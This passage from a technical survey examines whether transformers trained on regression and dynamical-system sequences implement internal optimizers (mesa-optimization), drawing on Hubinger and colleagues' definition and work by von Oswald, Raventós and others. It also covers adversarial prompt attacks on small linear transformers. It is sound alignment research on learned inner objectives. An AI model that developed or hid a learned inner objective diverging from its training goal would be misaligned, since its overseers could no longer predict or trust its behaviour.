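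Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on the same task as Garg and colleagues. They froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer to measure how well that layer's vectors could predict the answer. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to the readout's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

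They also trained on inputs with κ = 100. Half the eigenvalues were 100 and half were 1, in directions that changed with every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner works for such data. Gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer network matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary inputs.

These results rule out plain gradient descent but don't establish that the network uses Newton's method. Its progress also matched that of BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates "some second-order method". They prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k Newton iterations, but a network that does three iterations per layer can't have learned this construction, which does one. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to logistic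 regression, but it too covers only what transformers can represent.

The two algorithms are also more similar than their names suggest. A gradient step raises the highest power of S in the estimate by one, while a Newton iteration roughly doubles it. A GD++ layer triples the highest power in its transformed version of S, because λ(1 − γλ)² is a cubic. The cubic is flat near λ = 1/(3γ), so eigenvalues within 10% of that value end up within 1% of one another. GD++ can therefore converge at a second-order rate if each layer has a suitable γ. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues found a second-order rate for a variant of gradient descent, and they count this as support for their own claim. The remaining dispute is mostly about the mechanism inside a deep softmax network, which neither group has traced.

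### Applying one layer repeatedly

A looped transformer applies the same layer L times, so it needs only one copy of a repeated step. This partly answers the objection that training has no way to coordinate copies of the step across layers.

*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) studies such a network with linear attention and Gaussian inputs. It proves that the training loss is lowest when the network takes L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. It also proves that training gets close to this minimum when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

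The theorem's conditions are narrow. It restricts the weights so that a layer can't change the inputs, which excludes GD++ by assumption. It also needs very long prompts, about a million examples for two loops and two-dimensional inputs. With that many examples, a single preconditioned step is almost exact, so a second step can improve the result very little.

Repeating a layer helps show what it minimizes. When von Oswald and colleagues repeatedly applied a layer trained for one step, its predictions diverged, because its learned step size was best for a single step. After they multiplied each update by 0.75, the loss fell steadily over 50 applications, exactly as it did for gradient descent. This is some evidence that the layer reduces the squared error, rather than a function invented so that the layer minimizes it in one step. A looped network also produces a series of improving candidates,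 which brings it closer than a single layer to the search in Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although it never scores or compares those candidates.

### Kernel gradient descent and mirror descent

Language models use softmax attention and predict discrete tokens, and softmax can be an advantage for such tasks. In *Softmax > Linear* (2025), Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh trained a single softmax layer to classify points on a sphere. In the main experiment, each prompt contained 100 labelled points from five new classes. They found that the layer mostly learned a step of kernel gradient descent.

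A kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of two inputs after a transformation into features, and it lets a method use the features without computing them. For inputs of length one, the exponential in softmax attention is, up to a constant, a Gaussian kernel, which is large for inputs that lie close together. One gradient step from zero gives the query the class scores

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x_q)

where yᵢ is a vector with a 1 in the position of example i's class. A softmax layer computes the same sum, except that its denominator makes the step size η depend on the prompt and the query. After a search for the best kernel width and step-size constant, this formula closely matched the trained layer. Some training runs found a different strategy, in which the layer attended to the most distant points and ruled out their labels.

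"Gradient descent" describes this layer only loosely. Because the step size changes with the query, no single update to a set of weights gives the layer's answers for all queries. The layer could equally be called kernel smoothing, an older method in which nearby examples count for more. Von Oswald and colleagues note that both descriptions fit any single layer of this kind, but argue that the smoothing view is less useful for deeper networks, which can take several steps.

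Mirror descent adapts gradient descent to quantities such as probabilities, which have to stay positive and add up to one. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used sequences in which each token depends on one of the m tokens before it. A table of transition probabilities is the same for all sequences, so the network can store it in its weights. The hidden probabilities λ₁, ..., λₘ that the relevant token lies 1, ..., m places back differ from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer them from the prompt. If ℓ is the log-likelihood of the sequence, a step of mirror descent is

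λᵢ ← λᵢ exp(η ∂ℓ/∂λᵢ) / Σⱼ λⱼ exp(η ∂ℓ/∂λⱼ)

Starting from equal probabilities, this is a softmax, which attention already computes. D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer that takes one such step:

- For each token, layer 1 works out how likely each earlier position is to be responsible. If the token has probability 0.6 given the token one place back and 0.2 given the token two places back, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.
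- Layer 2 averages these shares over the sequence.
- Layer 3 turns the averages into estimates of λ and uses them to predict the next token.

Trained networks closely matched the construction in their predictions, attention patterns and learned transition table. The evidence that deeper networks implement several steps of mirror descent is weaker, because they matched it only in performance. D'Angelo and Flammarion also prove that the one-step estimate is a first-order approximation to the Bayesian answer.

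### One network that switches algorithms

A network might also use different algorithms for different prompts. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained one transformer on regression prompts whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. It came close to the best ridge regression for each noise level, although the two levels call for different penalties and the prompts did not include the noise level. Another network, trained on a mixture of regression and classification, matched least squares on the first task and logistic regression on the second. Networks trained on only one task did worse on the other.

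They describe two ways to build such a network by hand. In one, the network sets aside some of the examples, fits ridge regression to the rest with several penalties, and keeps the fit with the lowest error on the held-out examples. In the other, an attention layer checks whether the labels take only two values, and the network then uses logistic regression if they do and linear regression if they don't.

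The method that compares penalties is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than anything else here, because it generates candidates and scores them on an explicit objective. But Bai and colleagues showed only that trained networks behave as if they select an algorithm. With two possible noise levels, the Bayesian prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from two ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data. A network that approximated this average would behave in much the same way without selecting an algorithm.

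Such a network can switch between objectives it learned in training, but its objective can't be changed freely, so it is far less retargetable than ordinary training software. The prompt can switch it from squared error to logistic loss, much as in the case of three losses that a commenter put to nostalgebraist. But a user can't write a new loss, such as absolute error, into the prompt and expect the same procedure to minimize it. Bai and colleagues prove that attention with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero, can approximate gradient descent on many convex losses, but their construction requires different network weights for a different loss.

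### Why a match does not identify the algorithm

With 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, only one weight vector fits the data. Newton's method, the exact least-squares formula and a long run of gradient descent all find it. A network that solves the problem will match all three, so its final output can't show which one it uses.

Comparing unfinished solutions avoids this problem but gives researchers more freedom to find a match. Blaine objected that von Oswald and colleagues could adjust GD++'s free parameters until the curves fitted, and suspected that they had searched for an algorithm that worked. This objection is minor for the looped network, because two numbers were enough to reproduce its predictions on thousands of new prompts and its weights matched too. It is more serious for the five-layer network, which required 10 tuned numbers and had no match in the weights. Fu and colleagues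 had a similar freedom, since they chose the best-matching number of iterations for each layer. The network also may not use the estimates that they extracted from each layer's vectors.

Blaine also took any cosine below 1 to mean that the two models were different. Strictly, this is correct, but a network that ran gradient descent with small numerical errors would also have a cosine below 1. Two models can also differ despite a high cosine, because cosine ignores length. Weights twice as large as the correct ones still have a cosine of 1 with them.

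A better test is to look for prompts on which the candidate algorithms disagree. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can make a trained one-layer linear transformer predict any chosen number by changing one example. For the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), one gradient step of size 0.2 predicts 3 for the query 3. To make it predict 100, an attacker can raise the second target from 4 to about 165.7. Least squares would predict 200 from the same altered prompt, so the attack works only if the network uses the algorithm that the attacker assumed.

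Attacks on the one-layer transformer did not transfer to GPT-2-style networks, and attacks transferred poorly between those networks and least squares. Attacks transferred easily between small transformers, but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random seed. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may have learned different algorithms, or the same algorithm with approximations that fail differently on unusual inputs. In either case, the networks make similar predictions on ordinary prompts but different ones elsewhere, so a name like "least squares" describes them reliably only near their training data.

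The vulnerability is not itself evidence of a hidden goal. The one-layer network fails because its rule cannot recognize and discard outliers, a weakness shared by ordinary least squares. Further training on altered prompts made the GPT-2-style networks much more robust, even when the attacker changed more examples than in training. The errors also match whatever target the attacker chooses, rather than consistently serving a different objective.

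## Transformers trained to predict the next state of a dynamical system

In the regression experiments, researchers laid out every prompt as a set of examples and trained the network to learn from them. Language models get no such help, since they learn only to predict the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a paper they revised in 2024, trained transformers in this second way on sequences of vectors, and then looked for gradient descent inside them. The training loss, averaged over sequences, was

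L(θ) = ½ Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − fₜ(s₁, …, sₜ; θ)‖²

where fₜ is the network's prediction after it has seen t elements. This is a stronger test than regression because the loss doesn't mark any element as an input or a target. If a trained network fits a model to the sequence in front of it, then training produced the inner learning problem as well as a method for solving it.

### The sequences

A dynamical system is a rule that turns each state into the next. Von Oswald and colleagues used rules of the form

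hₜ₊₁ = W g(hₜ) + noise, sₜ = C hₜ + noise

where h is the state and s is the part of it that the network sees. The matrix W is orthogonal, which means that it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Like the hidden vector in the regression prompts, W was drawn afresh for every sequence. There were three kinds of system:

- In fully observed linear systems, g does nothing and the network sees the whole state, usually 10 numbers.
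- In partly observed linear systems, the state has 15 numbers and the network sees 5 combinations of them. The matrix C that forms the combinations also changes with every sequence.
- In nonlinear systems, g is a small MLP and the network sees the whole state. Only W changes between sequences, so the network can learn g in training.

Most sequences had 50 elements. The networks ranged from a single layer of linear attention to a GPT-2-style transformer with seven softmax layers and MLPs.

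### Early layers pair up the elements

For a fully observed linear system, the obvious way to estimate W is to treat each element as an input and its successor as the target. After t elements, the squared error of an estimate Φ is

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σⱼ ‖sⱼ₊₁ − Φsⱼ‖²

with j running from 1 to t − 1. This is the inner loss that von Oswald and colleagues proposed. It closely resembles the training loss, since both add up the errors of next-element predictions, but it covers only the elements seen so far and only linear predictors. The two therefore have little room to conflict on sequences like those in training.

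As with regression prompts that list inputs and targets separately, the network must first combine each pair of consecutive elements in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues predicted that an early layer would do this by copying the previous element into each token, which they call token binding. In the trained seven-layer transformer, the first layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous tokens, whatever they contained. A linear probe on that layer's output at position 50 recovered element 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier elements. The output also responded mainly to small changes in the current and previous elements.

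Partly observed systems are a sharper test because the inner loss must take a different form. A single five-number observation can't determine the 15-number state, but without noise, three consecutive observations generally can. The next observation is then a linear function of the last three, so least squares works if each token contains at least three observations. In networks trained on these systems, the first layer's output contained the current observation and the four before it. The extra two plausibly help with noise. In nonlinear systems, the early MLPs learned features from which a linear probe could recover g(h), and the binding followed.

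In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) called the resulting pairs a "mesa-dataset" and compared the process to sliding a window along the sequence. Language models have a similar copying step in circuits called induction heads.

### Later layers reduce the loss

Once the tokens contain pairs, one layer of linear attention can take a gradient step from Φ = 0, much as it does in regression. The prediction is

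Φsₜ = η Σⱼ (sⱼ·sₜ) sⱼ₊₁

Suppose W turns a two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees, so the sequence runs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0) and so on. After three elements, a step with η = 1 correctly predicts (0, −1). After five elements, the same step predicts (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). Two pairs in the sum now each contribute (0, 1), so a fixed step size can't suit every position.

More layers could correct this, but repeating the gradient step doesn't work as it did in regression. In a network that predicts every next element, each token sees only the tokens before it. The token at position 10 would take its first step using 9 pairs, and the one at position 40 using 39, so a second layer would combine errors from many different estimates of W. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore proposed that the layers leave the pairs alone and transform the current element instead:

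qₜ = (Sₜ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ, with Sₜ = Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ

A single gradient step with η = 1 that uses qₜ in place of sₜ gives the ridge regression answer with penalty 1/λ. In the example, S₅ is twice the identity matrix, so without a penalty q₅ is half of s₅ and the prediction becomes (0, 1). The network doesn't have to invert a matrix, because each layer can improve an estimate of qₜ:

q ← q + α (sₜ − (Sₜ + I/λ) q)

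This is the Richardson iteration, an old method for solving linear equations. Von Oswald and colleagues also use a faster variant that adds a momentum term.

The simple version of the procedure is equivalent to gradient descent on Φ. Starting from q = 0, K rounds and the final step give exactly the prediction that K steps of gradient descent on the ridge loss would give. However, no layer contains an estimate of W. The successive candidates for W exist only through the predictions they imply for the current element, which makes it harder to argue that the network searches through them in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

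### Evidence from trained networks

The evidence is clearest for a single layer of linear attention whose input already contains the pairs. Its loss converged to that of one gradient step with the best step size. Its outputs matched those of the gradient step perfectly once von Oswald and colleagues also let the step start from a learned estimate instead of zero.

In a six-layer linear network, the behaviour of each attention head depended on two matrix products, KᵀQ and OV, which together had 3,200 entries. After training, these matrices consisted largely of square blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced each block with its average diagonal value times the identity, which left 16 numbers per head. The simplified network had nearly the same test loss as the original, and so did a network with weights halfway between the two.

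This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the weights and measured the effect. It shows that the network's accuracy depends on a very regular computation that treats all coordinates alike, as a general regression method would. But they found the resulting formula hard to interpret and could not connect it exactly to their proposed algorithm, so they turned to probes.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one set of linear probes to recover the next element sₜ₊₁ from each layer, and another to recover the preconditioned element qₜ. Both sets became more accurate with depth and sequence length, in linear networks and in full transformers. This evidence is correlational. The probes for sₜ₊₁ would improve with depth in any network that builds up its prediction gradually. The qₜ result is more specific, since few other methods need qₜ. However, qₜ is correlated with sₜ, which the network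 has from the start, so only the improvement from layer to layer counts as evidence. Von Oswald described the probe plots in his talk as "a cherry picked result".

A control experiment makes the probe results more convincing. When every sequence used the same W, probes for qₜ did worse and barely improved with depth, and even a one-layer network predicted far better than a gradient step. The networks had apparently stored W in their weights. Next-element prediction is therefore not enough to produce the mechanism unless the sequences also differ in a way the network can't memorize. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied environments favour learned optimizers, though a network that only ever sees one W has no need to optimize anything once it has learned that matrix.

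Von Oswald and colleagues also compared networks of k layers with k steps of their algorithm. For both three and seven layers, the transformer's error fell along the sequence almost exactly as the algorithm's did with the same number of steps. They tuned the algorithm's parameters for its best performance, without reference to the transformers, which avoids much of Blaine's complaint about their earlier work. For partly observed and nonlinear systems, the error curves matched when they gave the algorithm suitable features, either groups of past observations or the true function g.

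Matching errors are again correlational evidence, and they can't mean that each layer performs one step, because the seven-step version has six rounds of preconditioning and a final gradient step, while a seven-layer transformer that uses its first layer for binding has only six layers left. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, found a different relationship in linear networks trained on similar sequences without noise. Networks with up to three layers performed about as well as the same number of plain gradient steps. Beyond three layers, gradient descent had errors orders of magnitude lower than the linear networks, though a full transformer with softmax and MLPs beat gradient descent. Noise may explain part of the disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues, because it limits how low any method's error can go and can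 hide such gaps.

The best causal evidence about full transformers comes from replacing their layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer to imitate one softmax layer, using that layer's recorded inputs and outputs, then swapped it into the network. They tested elements with 4 to 60 dimensions. When the dimension was high enough, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. Replacing the first layer did not work, which is expected if it copies tokens, since sharp copying needs the softmax.

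This result counts against the idea that later layers look up the most similar past element and repeat what followed it, because such a lookup also relies on a sharp softmax. It doesn't show that the linear computation is the proposed one. Von Oswald and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would alter the internal estimate of qₜ during a forward pass and check whether the prediction changed as the algorithm implies.

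### When training converges to a gradient step

The experiments don't show why training finds this solution or whether it always does. Theorists have answered these questions for one layer of linear attention, with ready-made pairs and a simpler family of systems. These systems have no noise, and W is diagonal with diagonal entries that are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates at its own constant rate without changing size.

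Sander and colleagues studied such sequences when they all start from a vector of ones. They proved that one gradient step gives the lowest possible training loss if every block of the layer's weights is a multiple of the identity matrix. They also showed that token format matters. If each token contains only one element, a layer with enough heads can predict perfectly using a closed formula, with no inner loss to reduce. The layer computes how far each coordinate turned between the last two elements and turns it by the same amount again.

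Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked whether training reaches the gradient step. They analysed training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from weights with two nonzero blocks, aI and bI. Their main condition is that certain products of the coordinates of the sequence's first element average to zero, which holds, for example, if the coordinates are independent draws from the same mean-zero Gaussian. Under this condition, they proved that training converges to weights that implement one step of gradient descent on the inner loss from Φ = 0, with step size ab/(t − 1). The final values of a and b depend on where training starts, but their product does not.

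The resulting predictor can be very poor. On a long sequence, the contributions from different coordinates average out, and the layer predicts ab·x² times the true value for a coordinate whose initial size is x. The average squared error is therefore proportional to the average of

x² (1 − ab·x²)²

and it is lowest when ab = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶], where E denotes an average over sequences. For a Gaussian with variance 1, this is 3/15, or 1/5. A coordinate that starts at 1 gets a prediction one fifth of the true value, while one that starts at 3 gets a prediction 1.8 times too large. Zheng and colleagues proved that the ratio averages 1/5 for Gaussian starts of any variance, however long the sequence. In the regression problem, by contrast, the error of a single layer shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

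They also gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the trained layer to succeed in the cases their convergence theorem covers. In essence, the same step size has to be right for every sequence. This holds if the first element has a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, but it fails for most of the commonly used distributions.

Outside the convergence theorem, training may not find plain gradient descent at all. Zheng and colleagues proved this for sequences that start from a vector of ones, the case that Sander and colleagues had studied. At the supposed solution, the training loss still has a nonzero gradient with respect to the off-diagonal weights, so training moves away from it. When Zheng and colleagues blocked those gradients, training did converge to the gradient step, which suggests that the earlier result depended on restricting the weights. In their simulations without the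 restriction, the layer learned dense matrices M₁ and M₂ with strong diagonals, and its estimate of W had the form

Φ ∝ M₂ (Σⱼ sⱼ₊₁sⱼᵀ) M₁

They describe this as roughly preconditioned gradient descent. They say in the abstract that trained transformers generally don't perform plain gradient descent, but their proof covers only this one starting vector.

A single layer has similar trouble with noisy systems whose states would shrink without the noise. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, studied the one-dimensional system xₜ = w·xₜ₋₁ + noise, with w between 0 and 1. The long-run variance of x is σ²/(1 − w²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is about 1.1σ² for w = 0.3 and 5.3σ² for w = 0.9. A gradient step sized for the first system therefore makes predictions almost five times too large for the second. In regression,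 the layer can learn a suitable rescaling during training because the distribution of the inputs doesn't depend on the hidden weights. Cole and colleagues proved that, for a slightly restricted linear layer, the worst-case error stays above a fixed positive value even for infinitely long sequences.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers on shrinking systems, with eigenvalues between 0.3 and 0.9, and these layers still matched one gradient step. Training can thus produce a gradient step even where no single step works well. More layers can in principle overcome this limitation. Cole and colleagues constructed a linear transformer that uses Richardson iteration and has an error of order log(T)/T after T elements. The number of layers it needs grows only as log T. They leave open whether training would produce such a model.

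### How far the claim extends

Von Oswald and colleagues call their system a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say more work is needed to characterize the phenomenon outside their controlled setting. They note that their sequences are continuous and lack the deep hierarchical structure of language. In his talk, von Oswald said that they did not really study language models and called the setting "very, very toyish". A workshop version of the paper, *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues), had proposed the broader hypothesis that transformers perform well because of an "architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". The abstract of the revised paper no longer mentions this bias.

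Sander and colleagues offered some evidence that linear dynamics are relevant to language. They split *Moby Dick* into sequences of five tokens, converted the tokens into GPT-2's input vectors, and fitted a separate matrix W to each sequence. Sequences with a noticeable fitting error were four times as common in shuffled text as in the original. But each sequence has only four transitions between vectors of more than a thousand dimensions, so some matrix will fit almost any sequence perfectly unless a token repeats with a different neighbour. The comparison therefore mostly measures how often such repeats occur, and is weak evidence about whether language follows a linear rule that a transformer could infer.

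## How the range of training tasks shapes what the model fits in context

In their experiments on dynamical systems, von Oswald and colleagues drew a new matrix W for every sequence, so their networks could not succeed by memorizing a single W. Most training sets are less varied. They contain many tasks but not all of them, and the designers hope the network will also handle the ones left out. Whether it does depends on what it fits to a new prompt, which may not be what the designers wanted.

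### Averaging over the tasks seen in training

On the account of Xie and colleagues, a model trained on text from many hidden concepts completes a prompt by averaging over those concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, and each new example shifts the second factor towards the concepts that fit it. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that states the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Biographies seldom jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so such a prompt is improbable under the training distribution. They proved that the predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than these unnatural jumps obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned its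 training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those it was trained on, so it offers no guarantee for a new concept.

Regression has an exact counterpart. If training used only M weight vectors w₁, ..., w_M, equally often, the lowest possible training loss comes from the estimate

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Suppose the training tasks were lines through the origin with a slope of either −1 or +1, and the noise had variance 0.5. A new task has slope 0.3, and the prompt contains four observations at x = 1 that average 0.3. Because 2σ² = 1, the exponent is just the sum of squared errors. The scatter of the observations around their average adds the same amount for both slopes and cancels. What remains is 4 × (0.3 − 1)² = 1.96 for slope +1 and 4 × (0.3 + 1)² = 6.76 for slope −1. Slope +1 is therefore e^4.8, or about 121.5, times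 as probable as −1, and the estimate is

ŵ = (121.5 − 1) / (121.5 + 1) ≈ 0.98

Ridge regression with a prior variance of 1 has a penalty of 0.5 and gives

ŵ = (4 × 0.3) / (4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.27

More data make the two-slope learner's estimate worse. With eight observations and the same average, its estimate rises to 0.9999, while ridge regression's moves to 0.28. But on a training task with slope 1, where the four observations average exactly 1, the two-slope learner is right to six decimal places and ridge regression predicts only 0.89. Training on two slopes therefore favors the two-slope learner, even though it fails on a slope outside the training set.

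### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these two learners a transformer resembles. They drew M weight vectors from a standard Gaussian in 8 dimensions and used only those vectors in training. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, with fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance 0.25. Their main network was an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step. They compared its predictions with those made by averaging over the M training vectors and those made by ridge regression, which is optimal for new vectors drawn from the same Gaussian.

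With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's predictions matched the average over those tasks. They were excellent on the training tasks but poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than averaging over the training tasks could.

Performance changed smoothly with the number of training tasks, M, so Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences per task while keeping M fixed. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data eventually made the network specialize in those tasks. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it instead brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the average over the training vectors would have had a lower training loss. The threshold stayed the same when they trained for twice as many steps.

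Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise storage of the 32,768 training vectors could explain this. They replaced each vector in the formula with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still outperformed the modified formula. The threshold also grew only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks as the dimension rose from 8 to 32, while the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. The network therefore can't have come close to ridge regression merely because its training tasks filled the space.

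The result supports Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied environments favour general procedures over ready-made responses. In their account, though, training builds the general procedure because it scores better on the base objective. Above the threshold, the transformer learned ridge regression, a general procedure that scored slightly worse on that objective, so something other than the training loss must have favoured it. Raventós and colleagues suspect an implicit form of regularization, and they found that weight decay, an explicit penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold.

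### Generalizing first and memorizing later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed that the missing factor is simplicity. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. In each, they compared a transformer with a memorizing predictor, which averages over the D tasks in the training set, and a generalizing predictor, which averages over the whole distribution those tasks came from. They modelled the transformer's output as a mixture in which the memorizing predictor has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

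η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is its disadvantage in complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and raising the sizes to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the transformer's outputs.

Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network generalizes. Later the loss term can overtake it, and the network turns to memorizing. The switch comes when η = 0, at

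N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks lengthens the list to be memorized and shrinks the advantage of memorizing it, so N* grows faster than the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio ΔK/ΔL would quadruple the training time before the switch. The model closely reproduced the transformers' predictions, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.97 for regression. This is evidence only about behaviour, since Wurgaft and colleagues did not look for two predictors inside the network. They also fitted the model to sequences from training tasks and left extending it to new tasks for later work.

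The two groups disagree about whether networks trained on many tasks eventually drift towards memorizing them. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, longer training only brought the network closer to ridge regression. They trained smaller networks, which had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for up to two million steps and saw no reversal. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that networks drift slowly towards memorizing even when task diversity is high, as they show in the urn task. Both findings could hold if N* was beyond two million steps, in which case the threshold would partly reflect how long the networks were trained. But Wurgaft and colleagues also note that N* can approach infinity when the two predictors give nearly the same outputs, so some networks may never switch in practice.

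For safety, it matters more that the switch happens than exactly when. A network can lose its ability to handle new tasks while its training loss keeps falling, even if nobody changes the loss function or the data. A designer who tested it only on training tasks would see steady improvement.

The effect of network size on this balance depends on which part of the network is larger. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider MLPs led to more memorizing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters after eight labelled examples. Labels never changed during training, so the network could either store them or read them from the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested reading by assigning new labels at random within each prompt, and storage by leaving the query's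 character out of the examples. Networks with 12 layers were better than networks with 4 at using the prompt and worse at recalling stored labels. A larger image encoder had the opposite effect and almost eliminated learning from the prompt.

Chen and colleagues suggest that memorizing and generalizing compete because the network encodes the examples and the query in the same space. When they gave the examples and the query separate pathways and combined the results with an inner product, the new network did well on both tests. Memorizing and generalizing may therefore compete only in certain architectures.

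Researchers also disagree about what counts as "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call the ridge-like network non-Bayesian because ridge regression is not optimal for a prior of M tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that it is optimal for the distribution behind those tasks, and that a preference for simple predictors can make it a rational choice. If the prior is left open, calling a network Bayesian rules out little. But whatever its prior, a Bayesian learner must meet a testable condition when the order of the examples carries no information. Its current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior knowledge, cites evidence that language models violate this condition.

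### Inputs unlike those in training

A network that has seen unlimited tasks can still fail when something other than the task changes. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett worked out which changes a single trained layer of linear attention survives. When prompts are long, both in training and in testing, the layer's prediction is approximately

x_q · Λ⁻¹ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

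where Λ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. They considered three kinds of change:

- The task may change freely. The layer handles weight vectors of any length and direction, and if the targets are a nonlinear function of the inputs, it finds the best linear fit.
- The query may come from a different distribution than the examples. With few examples this can fail, because a query at right angles to all of them gets a prediction of zero.
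- The inputs may not change in scale. If all of them are c times as large as in training, the prediction is c² times the right answer, so inputs three times as large make it nine times too large.

Ordinary least squares passes the third test because it divides by the covariance of the inputs in the prompt, whereas the trained layer divides by a covariance fixed during training.

A single layer trained on inputs of varying scale still fails to adapt to the scale. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett considered inputs whose variance λ in each direction is drawn afresh from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With long prompts, training settles on the multiplier E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6, and the average prediction is a third of the right answer. GPT-2-style networks did better. Those trained with a fixed variance of 1 coped with random variances of the same average size, but failed when the variances were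 four or nine times as large. Training on random variances helped, though at nine times the size even these networks fell short of least squares. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports that training on varied variances helps models handle such changes.

These networks compute something close to the right formula only for inputs of the usual size. A wrong prior over tasks can't explain these errors, because a Bayesian learner takes the inputs as given, and its prior on w remains just as suitable when they grow. In line with this, *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) reports that the exact Bayesian formula was less sensitive to the scale of the inputs than a transformer trained on the same tasks. The transformer could partly handle inputs twice as large as usual, but couldn't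 handle much larger ones.

Examples that resemble one another cause a milder problem. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, showed that for linear attention in high dimensions, n weakly correlated examples are worth only

n(1 + ρ)/(k + ρ)

independent ones, if the query is unrelated to them. Here ρ is the noise variance and k, which equals 1 for independent examples, measures the correlation. With ρ = 0.25 and k = 3, 40 examples are worth about 15. The network loses accuracy because the prompt contains less information, and its errors don't point to any different objective.

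### A data set that is half wrong

von Oswald and colleagues found a failure of another kind when they took the transformers they had trained on dynamical systems and gave them regression prompts. Each prompt listed inputs and answers in turn, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., with yᵢ = Wxᵢ for a random orthogonal matrix W. The networks had never seen such a task, yet their errors fell as the prompt grew longer, after a brief initial rise.

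Transformers trained on dynamical systems did not reach the accuracy of ordinary regression on regression prompts. In a dynamical system, each element is the input for the next, so the early layers had learned to pair each element with the one after it. In a regression prompt, this produces the correct pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), but also spurious pairs (yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) that join an answer to the next, unrelated input. A prompt with n examples contains n − 1 spurious pairs, so almost half of the pairs the network fits are wrong.

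Least squares on the mixed data gives

Φ = (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ + Σ xᵢ₊₁yᵢᵀ)(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ)⁻¹

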